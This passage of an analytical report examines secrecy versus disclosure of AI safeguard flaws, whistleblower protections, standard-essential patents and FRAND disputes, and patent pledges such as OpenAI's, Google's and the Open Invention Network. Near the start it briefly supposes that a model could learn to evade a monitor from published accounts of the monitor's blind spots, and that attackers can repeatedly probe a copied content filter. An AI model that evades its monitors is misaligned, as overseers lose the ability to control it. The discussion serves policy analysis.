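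Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because an attacker may still find a flaw that the owner hasn't admitted. Secrecy also gives the owner a false sense of security and prevents outsiders, who might have found the flaw first, from examining the system. Publishing flaws also teaches other designers what to avoid.

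The usual practice in the field is a compromise called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes the finding. The security expert Bruce Schneier has pointed out that open code is safer only if people study it and developers promptly fix the flaws those people find.

The argument applies well to evidence about how safeguards perform. If a monitor misses a certain kind of sabotage, keeping the flaw secret does not fix it, and other companies' monitors may have the same weakness. Publishing the failure rate and test method gives an attacker little help.

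The computer security argument for openness applies less well to AI safeguards. Unlike an encryption system, a content filter has no secret key that its owner can change after publishing everything else. Anyone with a copy of the filter can privately test millions of prompts until one gets through, then use that prompt on the real product. Coordinated disclosure also depends on the developer being able to fix the flaw. Programmers can often repair a software bug within days, but nobody knows how to make a model resist every jailbreak, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

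With AI, the attacker may be the model itself, a risk Kerckhoffs did not have to consider. Developers train models on public text, so a later model could learn to evade a monitor from a detailed account of what the monitor misses. Developers can try to filter such documents out of the training data, but copies and summaries will spread.

Information about computing or training methods may help competitors without helping attackers. A developer that withholds it is protecting its revenue, which can be a legitimate reason for secrecy but is a weaker one when the information bears on public safety. Rules like California's, which make developers justify each redaction, would work better if developers also had to say whether they were protecting a commercial secret or preventing a security risk. An auditor could then check the stated reason, and the developer could publish details of a security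 flaw after fixing it.

### When employees may reveal secrets

Auditors depend on what a developer shows them. Employees may know what the developer left out, but most have signed confidentiality agreements. Katyal describes Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles, as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking such an agreement. She proposes stronger whistleblower protection to counter corporate secrecy.

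US law already limits trade secret claims against whistleblowers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, under which xAI sued OpenAI, gives immunity to people who disclose a secret "in confidence" to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The Act also protects disclosure in a sealed court filing. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the Act.

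The immunity does not cover an employee who goes to a newspaper, or to an evaluator such as METR. It may also fail to end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had taken company documents said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the employer's claim because the court did not yet have the facts needed to establish the immunity.

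Conduct can also be dangerous without being illegal, a gap that SB 53 partly fills. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so breaking a safety commitment can now be illegal. An employee who reports such a breach to an official in confidence should therefore qualify for the federal immunity too.

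SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on training speed and sees that a colleague has altered a test result may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected legal violation, but not for reporting a danger alone.

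The EU's trade secrets directive is broader than the American statute in one respect, because it excuses people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest, even if they do not go to an official. An engineer in Paris who gave a newspaper evidence of a concealed safety failure might have a defence to a trade secret claim, but the American statute would give an engineer in San Francisco no immunity for doing the same.

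## Could patents make a safety standard costly to follow?

Auditors and regulators can compare developers more easily if the developers all follow the same technical standards, and the EU is relying on such standards to put its AI Act into practice. But if a developer cannot follow a safety standard without using a patented invention, the patent owner can charge for compliance. A high charge would burden small developers most and give every developer a reason to ignore the standard where the law allows it.

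### How a patent becomes essential

Engineers from competing companies usually write technical standards together, in a committee of a standards body. Suppose a committee wants every phone and website to recognise AI-generated images. One company proposes its own patented way of marking them, and the committee adopts it. Nobody can then follow the standard without using the invention, so the patent is now a standard-essential patent (SEP).

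Standards bodies ask owners to declare such patents and to say on what terms they will license them. Most owners promise terms that are "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory", or FRAND. (American courts often drop "fair" and write RAND.) An owner who makes this promise can no longer refuse a competitor outright, in the way that Thomson Reuters refused to license its legal material to ROSS. The promise also weakens the owner's case for an injunction, since a US court will ask whether money could make up for the infringement, and the owner has already agreed to accept money. But the promise doesn't set a price, so the two sides have to negotiate one, and if they fail, a court may have to set it.

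Declaring a patent essential to a standard does not prove that it is. Owners usually judge this themselves, often before the standard is final. They have reason to declare too many patents, because a long list strengthens their position in negotiations and omitting a patent can cost them the right to enforce it. Lemley and Simcoe (2019), in *How Essential Are Standard-Essential Patents?*, compared declared patents litigated in US courts with similar undeclared patents. Courts upheld the declared patents more often but were less likely to find that the defendant had infringed them. Some companies may therefore be paying for patents they do not use.

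A standard also makes patent infringement easier to prove. AI developers are usually protected from patent suits because a patent owner struggles to find out what happens inside a rival's data centre. But if the rival advertises that it follows a standard, and the patent really is essential to that standard, the advertisement is close to an admission of infringement.

### Hold-up and royalty stacking

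Suppose a standards committee is choosing between two ways of marking images that work equally well. The first costs a developer $10 million to use, and one company has patented it. The second costs $12 million, and nobody owns it. Before the committee chooses, the patent is worth at most $2 million to each developer. If the royalty were $3 million, the first method would cost $13 million in total, and the committee would do better to choose the second.

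The committee chooses the first method. Developers build it into their products, and websites build detectors that recognise it. Switching to the second method would now cost a developer $50 million in new software and testing, on top of the $12 million to use it. The patent owner can therefore charge almost $52 million before the developer would rather switch. In this situation, which economists call hold-up, the extra $50 million comes entirely from the developer's commitment to the standard, not from any improvement in the invention.

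On this reasoning, a FRAND royalty should not exceed $2 million. The Federal Circuit similarly held in *Ericsson v. D-Link* (2014) that a royalty must reflect the value of the invention, not the value it gained from the standard's adoption. Patent owners object that this rule pays them too little. The standard may have succeeded partly because it included their invention, and a company that expects only $2 million may not invest in the research or may withhold the results from the committee.

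A standard can also become expensive to follow when many patent owners each charge a small fee, a problem called royalty stacking. Suppose 30 companies own patents essential to the standard and each charges 1% of a product's price. A developer with $100 million in sales and $80 million in other costs would owe $30 million in royalties and lose $10 million a year. If the developer gives up, the owners collect nothing, but none of them can solve the problem alone. An owner that halves its fee gives up half its royalty income and reduces the total only from 30% to 29.5%.

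### Three disputes over FRAND terms

In 2010 Motorola offered Microsoft a licence to patents on Wi-Fi and on H.264, a standard for compressing video, at 2.25% of the price of products such as the Xbox, which would be $6.75 on a $300 console. Microsoft sued, arguing that the offer broke Motorola's promises to two standards bodies. Microsoft was not a party to those promises, but the courts treated them as contracts made for the benefit of anyone who uses the standards, according to the case summary from Midpage, a legal research service.

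Judge James Robart set the royalties at 3.471 cents a unit for the Wi-Fi patents and 0.555 cents for the video patents. The law firm Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein compares the result, $1.8 million (a yearly figure, according to JD Supra), with the roughly $4 billion that Motorola would have received under its offer. One reason for the gap was that Microsoft used only 11 of Motorola's 24 essential patents, as Courthouse News reported. Another was the combined cost of paying royalties to many patent owners, known as stacking. Robart noted that at least 92 companies owned patents essential to Wi-Fi, and that if each charged what Motorola wanted at trial (1.15% to 1.73%), the total would exceed the price of the console.

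A jury also found that Motorola had breached its promise, partly by seeking injunctions while the dispute over the price continued. It awarded Microsoft $14.52 million, which covered legal fees and the cost of moving a distribution centre out of Germany to escape an injunction there. A federal appeals court upheld the outcome in 2015.

The case shows that a court can reduce an excessive demand, but also how vague FRAND is. Robart wrote 207 pages and still found that any Wi-Fi royalty between 0.8 and 19.5 cents would have been reasonable, a 24-fold range. A small developer could not afford such a trial and might accept a poor offer to avoid it.

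*Huawei v. ZTE* concerned injunctions in Europe. Huawei owned a patent essential to 4G phone networks and asked a German court to stop ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, from using it without a licence. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice when such a request is an abuse of a dominant market position. The Court answered in 2015 with a sequence of steps:

1. The owner tells the user which patent it is infringing and how.
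2. The user says that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer, stating the royalty and how it calculated it.
4. The user accepts, or promptly makes a FRAND counter-offer in writing.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the user provides security, such as a bank guarantee, for what it may owe.

An owner who follows these steps can seek an injunction against a user who stalls. The Court did not explain how to decide whether an offer is FRAND, and national courts have disagreed about how strictly each side must follow the sequence. Nearly ten years later, Wolters Kluwer's *Restoring Balance in SEPs Governance* described the ruling as "unfinished business".

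In August 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Unwired Planet v. Huawei* that Huawei must accept a worldwide patent licence on terms set by the court or face an injunction in the UK (Simmons & Simmons' *Supreme Court upholds jurisdiction to set Global FRAND licence terms* (2020)). Unwired Planet had bought phone patents from Ericsson and offered Huawei a worldwide licence. Huawei wanted a licence for the UK alone, arguing that a British lawsuit should decide only what it owed for British patents (Conflict of Laws (2020)). The trial judge, Colin Birss, had been the first anywhere to set a fee for a global licence, according to JUVE Patent. In a related case that the Supreme Court decided at the same time, the UK accounted for only about 1% of the Huawei sales in dispute, so the threat of an injunction in a small market can determine what a company pays worldwide.

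Huawei also complained that Unwired Planet had given Samsung a lower price. The court held that a FRAND promise does not entitle every user to the best price. *Supreme Court hands Unwired Planet victory in FRAND dispute* (2020) notes that the court also rejected Huawei's antitrust claims, because Unwired Planet had been willing to license on FRAND terms. A patent owner might therefore charge an AI start-up more than it charges a large competitor for the same safety patent without breaking its FRAND promise.

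### Do users delay payment?

Patent owners have the opposite complaint, which lawyers call hold-out. A company can use the standard immediately, refuse to pay, and wait to see who sues. Suppose a fair licence costs $10 million and losing a lawsuit adds $2 million in legal costs. If only half the owners sue, and the company loses every case, it pays an average of $6 million per owner, compared with $10 million if it had paid everyone at the start. Waiting is unattractive only if the company also risks an injunction or extra damages. The two sides therefore fight hard over injunctions, which owners want as protection against hold-out and users fear will lead to hold-up.

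Negotiations are confidential, so it is hard to measure how often either happens. In *Do Standard-Essential Patent Owners Behave Opportunistically?*, Love, Lefouili and Helmers examined US lawsuits filed between 2010 and 2019 over standard-essential patents, and found signs of opportunism by the owners in most of them. But lawsuits arise when negotiations fail, and the many licences that companies sign without a dispute may be quite different.

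*An Empirical Examination of Patent Holdup* (Galetovic, Haber and Levine, 2015) tested whether hold-up affected whole industries. If patent owners were overcharging, prices should fall more slowly in industries that depend on standard-essential patents than elsewhere. Instead, quality-adjusted prices in these industries fell the fastest in the US economy. This is good evidence that hold-up did not cripple the phone industry, but cheaper chips were also pushing prices down, so prices might have fallen even faster without hold-up.

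Estimates of royalty stacking depend on whether they count what patent owners ask for or what they receive. Armstrong, Mueller and Syrett (2014), in *The Smartphone Royalty Stack*, added up public royalty demands and reached a total of more than $120 for a $400 phone. Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki (2018) estimated that phone makers paid about 3.4% of the value of their phones, or about $14 on a $400 phone. Discounts and cross-licences explain part of the difference, and unpaid royalties may explain another part. The low figure is therefore evidence against severe stacking, but it is also consistent with widespread hold-out. There is no decisive evidence that either stacking or hold-out is a serious problem, and direct evidence on hold-out is especially thin.

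### Where reform stands

In 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation meant to help smaller companies negotiate with large patent owners. It would have created an EU register of standard-essential patents and required random checks of whether they were essential, according to Linklaters' *EU SEP Regulation battle escalates*. In many disputes, the two sides would also have had to complete a procedure of up to nine months, ending in a non-binding opinion on the price, before a court could decide the case.

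The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. Patent owners such as Nokia welcomed this, and companies that pay royalties criticised it. Nine governments, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, had asked in May to continue the discussions, according to the European Parliament's *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation*. The Parliament has sued the Commission, and its members voted 334 to 294 to support the lawsuit, Euronews (2025) reported. The Parliament argues that the withdrawal upset the balance of power between the EU's institutions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Action brought on 14 November 2025* (2026).

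A win for the Parliament would revive the proposal but not enact it, because the member states have never agreed on a position. Commissioner Stéphane Séjourné has said that the ideas could return in a new proposal or by another route, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Until then, national courts and the Unified Patent Court will continue to decide when a patent owner can get an injunction, as the patent news site ip fray points out.

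The UK government consulted between July and October 2025 on measures that included a special court procedure for setting licence rates. ip fray's *IP Europe, Nokia welcome definitive withdrawal of EU SEP Regulation* suggests that a German court might respond to such a procedure with orders protecting patent owners from it. The British reform could therefore make rate-setting cheaper in the UK but also lead to more cross-border litigation.

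American policy has changed with each administration. In 2013 the Justice Department and the patent office warned that orders excluding products could harm the public when the patent owner had made a FRAND promise. In 2019 the two agencies and the government's standards institute replaced that statement with one more favourable to patent owners. All three withdrew the new statement in June 2022 without replacing it. The patent office set up a working group on standard-essential patents at the end of 2025. The Justice Department's recent support for injunctions in other patent cases suggests that the present administration also favours patent owners.

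### The patent rules for AI standards

With no general law on the subject, a developer's protection depends mostly on the patent policy of the body that wrote the standard. Four sets of rules cover the main AI standards:

| Body | What it standardises | Patent terms | Who has to honour them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC | Compliance with the EU AI Act | Free or FRAND, as the owner chooses | Owners who sign a declaration, and later owners of the patent |
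| ISO and IEC | International AI standards | Free or FRAND, as the owner chooses | Owners who sign a declaration |
| C2PA | Records of where images, video and other content came from | Free, except for patents a participant excludes in advance | Participants in the working group, and later owners |
| Agentic AI Foundation (Model Context Protocol) | Connections between AI models and outside data or tools | Free, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Contributors, for patents that their contributions infringe |

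The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which is writing standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Most of the advice in the two bodies' patent guide is about dealing with patents early. The chair of each committee asks at meetings whether anyone knows of an essential patent. If the owner will license it for free or on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, the committee can proceed. If the owner refuses, the committee must review the draft and may remove the patented part.

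The CEN-CENELEC policy (2019) treats a licensing promise as irrevocable while the patent remains essential, and requires an owner who sells the patent to make the buyer accept the promise. This matters because companies like Unwired Planet buy patents to license them. But the policy does not require anyone to search for patents, and each owner decides "in her/his own judgment" whether a patent is essential. The two bodies also take no part in negotiations or disputes (CEN-CENELEC, *Patents and Standards*), so they will not tell a developer whether a royalty is reasonable.

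ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, offer patent owners the same choices under a policy they share with the UN's telecommunications agency. CEN and CENELEC based their policy on it. They also adopt many ISO and IEC standards, so a patent essential to an international AI standard can become essential to a European one too.

C2PA, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, chose free licences for its standard. The standard attaches a signed record to a file showing how it was made or edited. Any later change to the file breaks its link to the record, which reveals tampering. Participants in C2PA's technical group license their essential patents under the royalty-free rules of W3C, the body behind many of the web's standards. C2PA's *FAQs* states that users pay no licence fees, although companies that issue signing certificates may charge for them.

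C2PA's charter, which is based on a Joint Development Foundation template, allows participants to exclude a patent if they identify it in writing before the group adopts a standard. The group can then design around the patent while changes are still easy. A member that resigns is still bound by its promise for anything that was in the draft 45 days before it left. The charter also mentions passing the standard on to W3C or ISO. If ISO took over, new participants there could ask for FRAND royalties, but existing members would still be bound by their earlier promises.

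The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reports that it began in December 2025 and had 305 members by October 2026, including the US government's standards institute. It hosts ten projects for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to the foundation, the Model Context Protocol connects AI applications to outside data, and Agent2Agent lets agents exchange information and tasks.

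The governance rules of the Model Context Protocol require contributors to release code and specifications under the Apache licence, which includes a free patent licence from each contributor. The Apache licence suits software better than protocols because it covers the released work and versions derived from it, so it may not cover a company that writes entirely new code from the specification. C2PA's rules avoid that uncertainty because they cover anyone who implements the standard. The Apache licence also binds only contributors, so a company does not license its own patents by using the protocol.

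### Declared patents and owners outside the committee

None of these policies has yet produced a known dispute over a patent essential to an AI safety standard. The law firm CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) said in April that the rules of CEN and CENELEC "could lead to standards essential patents in the future", which suggests that CMS knew of no important ones. Some lawyers, though, already see the start of a market for such patents in a patent pool that IBM and others founded that month. The absence of essential patents from CEN and CENELEC's public list would be weak evidence that none exist, because the two bodies do not certify the list as complete and an essential patent can come from an application that is still confidential.

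Patent owners outside the standards committee are a greater danger because they have promised nothing. Those now suing OpenAI and Anthropic do not develop leading models and have little reason to join a committee that would limit what they can charge. They can also wait until the standard is published and then add matching claims to an old application, just as they can with a rival's product. If a safety standard became compulsory, such an owner could sue many of the companies that had to follow it.

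Patents can make a standard costly to follow even when its designers license their own for free. Google, Netflix and other companies designed the AV1 video compression format to be royalty-free and licensed their patents on those terms. In 2019 the licensing company Sisvel announced a pool of other owners' patents that it said were essential to AV1, and asked for 32 euro cents for each device with a screen. AV1's designers disputed the need for such licences, but a small manufacturer would still have to pay for legal advice to decide whether to pay Sisvel.

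### Techniques, processes and tests

Most standards for the EU AI Act tell companies how to organise their work. A list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, includes a published standard on quality management, a draft standard on risk management, and a standard on the skills that a professional AI ethicist needs. A standard might require a developer to list the risks of its product, give someone responsibility for each, and record what that person did. Such procedures are hard to patent in Europe, which does not treat a business method as an invention, and they may be too abstract to patent in the United States under *Alice*.

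Standards that prescribe a test are slightly riskier. If a standard says that a filter must block 95% of dangerous requests, a developer may use any filter that passes, so no patent on a particular filter is essential. But if only one known method can reach 95%, everyone needs that method. CEN and CENELEC's definition of an essential patent allows for this, because it depends on what is technically possible when they write the standard. A committee that sets the requirement at 90%, which three methods can reach, gives up some safety but lets developers choose among three suppliers. The test itself can also require patented technology, such as a way of generating attacks.

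Essential patents are most likely where a standard prescribes a technique, as Wi-Fi does. Two phones cannot communicate if each uses its own radio signal. By contrast, two developers can assess risks in different ways without causing each other any technical problems. A safety measure therefore carries the most patent risk when different companies' products have to work together:

| Safety measure | Must companies use the same technique? | Risk from essential patents |
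|---|---|---|
| Risk management and staff training | No | Low |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Only the same test, if results are to be comparable | Low to moderate |
| Content filters | No, if a standard sets only the result | Low to moderate |
| Reports of safety incidents | Only the same data format | Low |
| Signed records of a file's origin | Yes | Moderate, reduced by C2PA's free licences |
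| Watermarks that any detector can read | Yes | High |
| Identification and control of AI agents | Yes, if agents from different companies interact | Moderate to high |
| Safety functions built into chips | Yes, if one system must check every maker's chips | High |

Watermarking is the most likely early case. The AI Act says that developers' methods of marking AI-generated content should be interoperable as far as technically feasible. Google's and Anthropic's watermarks still need separate detectors, and a standard that let one detector work for every model would have to specify much of the watermarking method. Google has licensed the patents for the code it released. But Intel, Sony, Digimarc and others have also worked on marking content, and any of their patents that covered the common method would become more valuable.

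C2PA's main standard carries less of this risk because it relies on established methods. C2PA (2025) notes that its system of trusted certificates has existed for decades, so any patents on the original idea have expired. But because people can strip the signed record from a file, C2PA also lets developers add an invisible watermark that helps to find the record again. Its members' free licences cover what the standard specifies, so a developer that buys or copies a particular watermark may still need a separate licence for it.

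Agents raise a similar problem as they begin to buy things, use accounts and negotiate with each other. Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Agentic AI Foundation, says companies want to know how agents prove who they are and "who is accountable when one acts on their behalf". A rule that every agent must carry a verifiable identity, or obey a common stop signal, would work only if agents from different developers used the same protocol. Computer security companies have patented authentication methods for decades, and many of them make no AI models.

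Patents would probably add the most cost to safety standards for chips. Governments could require advanced chips to report their location or keep tamper-evident records of large training runs. Chip makers hold many patents, and a patent owner can take a chip apart to prove infringement. A 1% royalty on a single patent would add $300 to the price of a $30,000 chip, or $30 million to the cost of a data centre with 100,000 of them.

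The AI Act's standards are voluntary, which limits what a patent owner can charge developers who follow them. A developer that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but it may prove compliance in another way. It would not pay a royalty higher than the cost of that alternative. For a large company with many lawyers, the alternative may be cheap. A start-up may be unable to persuade a regulator without the standard, so the patent owner could charge it more.

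A committee can limit hold-up most cheaply by keeping a second method available. In the earlier example, switching methods cost $50 million because developers and websites had built everything around the patented one. Suppose the standard had instead required detectors to recognise both methods from the start, and this had cut the switching cost to $3 million. The developer could then change to the free method for $15 million in total, so the owner could ask for at most $5 million. Developers would pay somewhat more at first, but an owner who had stayed outside the committee could not trap them later, as long as that owner did not also hold a patent on the second method.

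## Do patent pledges and shared licences keep methods open?

A standards committee can obtain promises only from the patent owners who take part, and only for one standard, but owners can also make broader promises on their own. In a patent pledge, an owner publicly promises not to enforce some of its patents, or to enforce them only in stated circumstances. In a cross-licence, several owners allow each other to use their patents. Either can reassure a developer who wants to use a patented method. But neither requires a company to publish what it keeps secret or prevents owners outside the arrangement from enforcing their patents.

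### OpenAI's pledge, clause by clause

OpenAI promises in a single sentence on its website to "only use our patents defensively". The page is dated February 2025, but the law firm MBHB had already quoted and criticised the pledge in October 2024, in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems*. The pledge does not list specific patents, so it seems to cover everything OpenAI owns, including its filings on safety tools. It also does not distinguish between open and closed products. OpenAI does not define "defensively", but companies usually mean that they will use their patents only to countersue.

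A party loses this protection if it does any of the following:

| OpenAI's words | Who could lose protection |
|---|---|
| "threaten or assert a claim" | Anyone with a legal grievance, even if it has nothing to do with patents, such as an author who threatens to sue over copyright |
| "initiate a proceeding" | Anyone who sues, and perhaps a rival who complains to an antitrust regulator |
| "help someone else in such activities against us" | A company that pays for another's lawsuit, and perhaps an expert witness |
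| "engage in activities that harm us or our users" | Unclear: perhaps only fraudsters and hackers, perhaps any successful competitor |

The words "against us" probably apply to the first three rows, although one could argue from the grammar that suing anyone would count. Even if they do apply, the exceptions are broad. Companies that make defensive pledges usually withdraw them only from those who sue over patents, but OpenAI can withdraw its pledge from xAI and Apple, which sued it over trade secrets.

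The exception for harm could cancel the whole promise. MBHB argues that OpenAI could apply it to a company that competes with OpenAI in any market, to a critic, or to a business whose model gives poor answers to customers it shares with OpenAI. A court might read the exception more narrowly, because judges often interpret a vague item in a list in light of the items around it, and the other items here are hostile acts aimed at OpenAI. But in the ordinary sense of the word, a rival that takes OpenAI's customers does harm it, and so, at least in the short run, does a researcher who publishes a way around ChatGPT's safeguards. Competitors are the companies most likely to need the pledge, and they cannot be sure that it covers them.

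OpenAI could remove much of this doubt by defining harm. Tesla faced a similar problem after it promised in 2014 not to sue anyone who used its patents "in good faith". It later defined the phrase so that a company loses protection if, for example, it enforces its own patents against Tesla, challenges a Tesla patent, or sells a knock-off. These conditions favour Tesla, but a competitor can at least check whether it meets them.

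### When a promise binds its maker or a later owner

The law firm MBHB calls OpenAI's patent pledge an aspiration rather than an obligation. The pledge is not an ordinary contract because nobody gave OpenAI anything in return for it, and OpenAI can change the web page where it is published at any time. The firm concludes that a company sued by OpenAI could not use the pledge as a defence.

A patent pledge may protect companies that rely on it. US courts sometimes refuse to let a patent owner enforce a patent against someone it led to believe that it would not, a defence called equitable estoppel. The defendant must show that the owner's words or conduct misled it, that it relied on them, and that it would suffer real harm if the owner could now sue. Under this test, a start-up that read OpenAI's pledge, spent $5 million building a product around a patented search method, and was then sued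 by OpenAI would have a reasonable argument if it had kept a record of its decision. A start-up that had never heard of the pledge would not have that argument, because it could not have relied on the pledge.

The legal scholar Jorge Contreras has argued that courts should not require such individual proof, because a public pledge influences a whole market. Courts have not generally adopted his view. The exceptions also weaken the defence, since OpenAI could reply that no competitor could reasonably rely on a promise that excludes anyone who harms the company.

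A pledge may also lapse when a patent is sold, because the buyer has promised nothing. In the United States, a buyer generally takes a patent subject to the licences that earlier owners granted. The Federal Circuit also held in *Radio Systems v. Lalor* (2013) that estoppel against an earlier owner can bind a later one. But a general statement on a website is weaker than a licence, and MBHB thinks OpenAI's promise is unlikely to pass to a buyer. OpenAI could resolve this by promising to sell its patents only to buyers who accept the pledge.

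Concern for its reputation can make a company keep a patent pledge that a court might not enforce. In January 2005 IBM promised not to assert 500 patents against open-source software, which anyone may use, change and redistribute. Five years later it sent TurboHercules, a French company that sold an open-source substitute for IBM's mainframe computers, a list of patents it might be infringing, including two of the 500. After open-source developers protested, IBM said publicly that it stood by its promise and would not sue over the use of any of the 500 in open-source software. IBM gave up little by doing so, because it had many other patents it could assert.

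### Google's pledge and a licence that ends when the user sues

In 2013, Google made a narrower but firmer promise, the Open Patent Non-Assertion Pledge. The pledge first covered ten patents on MapReduce, a method of processing large amounts of data on many computers at once, and Google added others later. Google promised not to sue anyone for using these patents in free or open-source software. It may withdraw the promise only from a party that files, or profits directly from, a patent suit against Google's products or services. Google said the pledge would last for the life of the patents, even if it sold them.

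Google's pledge does not protect a start-up with a closed product, but OpenAI's would unless one of the exceptions applied. An open-source developer can rely much more on Google's pledge than on OpenAI's, because only a patent suit ends Google's. Google's patents on dropout and the Transformer are not known to be among those it pledged. Its spokespeople said in 2018 that it held such patents defensively, but that statement would be weaker evidence in court than a pledge because it contained no terms. People who use Google's own Transformer code are safer, because Google released it under the Apache licence.

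A company can also put its promise in the licence for a particular model. LexBlog describes OpenMDW, a licence for open AI models that covers the weights, code, data and documentation together. It gives users free permission under every relevant right, including patents, copyright and trade secrets. A user who sues someone, claiming that the model infringes the user's patents, loses all of those permissions unless the user is responding to a suit that somebody else began.

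OpenMDW's penalty for suing is harsher than the one in the Apache licence, which lets a company that sues keep its permission to copy the code. Under OpenMDW the company loses that permission too, so if it has built its products on the model, it would have to replace the model before suing.

The Linux Foundation (2026) released a revised version, OpenMDW-1.1, in May and announced that Nvidia planned to use it for future releases in four families of models, including its Nemotron language models. Nvidia would then license whatever patents it has on those models to everyone, including its competitors. However, the licence covers the released materials and probably not a different model that someone builds by the same method. It also cannot grant rights that other people hold. *For Approval*, a message in the Open Source Initiative's review of version 1.1, explains that a model's provider does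 not guarantee that it has cleared every right that might apply.

### Did earlier pledges spread technology?

In fields other than AI, companies have promised free use of some patents, and economists have tested whether anyone used them as a result. In January 2008 IBM, Nokia, Sony and the office equipment maker Pitney Bowes founded the Eco-Patent Commons. Its members promised not to enforce certain patents on environmentally friendly inventions against anyone who used them to benefit the environment. By the time it closed in 2016, it had covered 248 patents on 94 inventions.

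Contreras, Hall and Helmers (2018), in *Green Technology Diffusion*, compared how often later patents cited the pledged patents and similar patents outside the scheme, before and after the pledge. Citations to the pledged patents did not rise relative to the others, as they should have if free access had helped the inventions to spread. The sample was small, and citations miss companies that used an invention without patenting anything of their own. But the participants had no better evidence of use, because users did not have to register or tell anyone. A company that took part therefore could not show its managers that the pledge had achieved anything. The scheme also offered permission without practical help, and a patent rarely contains everything an engineer needs to make an invention work.

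IBM's patent pledge to open-source developers had a better result. Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016), in *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, studied software start-ups before and after IBM made the pledge and helped set up a shared collection of pledged patents. They counted the pledged patents related to each software market, such as databases or security, and found that start-ups introduced more open-source products in markets with more of these patents. The effect was stronger where inventions built heavily on earlier ones, and where a few companies owned most of the patents.

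IBM was also spending heavily on open-source software at the time, and it might have chosen to pledge patents in markets it expected to grow, so the pledge may explain only part of the effect the study found. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the effect was largest in the kinds of market where fear of a large patent owner should matter most.

The two studies differ in what users needed besides permission. If adopting a green invention costs $1 million in engineering and the risk of a lawsuit adds $50,000, a pledge removes less than 5% of the total cost. If a programmer can download working code and adapt it for $20,000, with the same lawsuit risk, a pledge removes more than 70%. AI methods that companies have published with code resemble the software case. For a training method whose details remain secret, a promise not to sue over the patent would achieve about as little as the Eco-Patent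 Commons did.

### The Open Invention Network

IBM, Sony, Philips and others founded and funded the Open Invention Network (OIN) in 2005 to protect Linux, the open-source operating system, from patent suits. When Toyota became the eighth full member, Fortune (2016) reported a one-time fee believed to be $20 million. Eight such fees would match the $160 million that OIN now gives as its total founding investment. Other companies joined for free and, in return, licensed their patents to each other for a defined list of software called the Linux System.

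OIN also buys patents. In 2009 it acquired 22 that Microsoft had sold, before a non-practising entity could get them. It licenses its own patents to members for any product, not only for Linux, so a member that sues another over Linux could lose that licence.

Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 License Agreement* contains terms that OpenAI's pledge lacks. A member that brings a patent claim against another over the Linux System loses its licence to OIN's patents on the day it files. If a member sues another over a different product that does much the same job as Linux, the defendant may suspend the licence it grants to the claimant until the claim ends. Members may sell their patents only to buyers who take them subject to the agreement, and any member can enforce the agreement directly against another.

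A member of Open Invention Network (OIN) can also limit its commitment with 30 days' notice. It then gives no licence to companies that join later, and additions to the list of covered software do not bind it. In exchange, OIN's patents protect only the products that the member was already selling. Its existing promises continue, so it cannot leave and then sue other members over software that the agreement already covers. Oracle chose to limit its commitment in March 2012, according to OIN. Oracle had been able to sue Google over patents in 2010, when both were members, because the disputed part of the Android phone software was not on the list.

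Open Invention Network (OIN) has grown to more than 4,100 members with over three million patents and applications, according to its *Facts at a Glance*. Microsoft joined in 2018, eleven years after claiming that free software infringed 235 of its patents. By then it was selling cloud services that ran on Linux, so its change of business may explain the decision better than OIN's influence does. No controlled study seems to have tested whether OIN reduced lawsuits or brought more companies into open-source software.

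OIN itself estimates that membership is worth $400,000 to $700,000 a year and that defending a patent case costs $4 million on average. Membership would have to spare a company one such case every ten years for the savings in defence costs alone to be worth $400,000 a year. That is plausible for a large technology company but not for most of the 4,100 members.

In January 2026 the Open Invention Network (OIN) began charging annual fees under a new agreement. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue pay $24,000 a year, and those with less than $10 million pay nothing. Existing members keep their current protection for free but must sign the new agreement to cover software that OIN adds later. Just over 300 have signed, about 7% of the membership, though they own about a third of the patents. Besides the fee, the need to sign is itself an obstacle, even for small members who would pay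 nothing.

The Open Invention Network (OIN, 2026) announcement describes the first addition as more than 650 software packages for uses such as networking, data centres and cars. OIN has been slower to cover AI. Managing IP's *‘Wait and see’* reports that OIN's chief executive, Keith Bergelt, explained why an update of the list left out AI technologies.

### The Shared AI License Foundation

In April 2026, Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech set up a separate body for AI, modelled on OIN. The five founders make up the board of the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL. The payments company Block and the design software company Figma joined as members, and eBay and TD Bank Group became board observers. Jamster Capital runs SAIL. Its founder, John Amster, also co-founded RPX, which buys patents to keep them away from non-practising entities.

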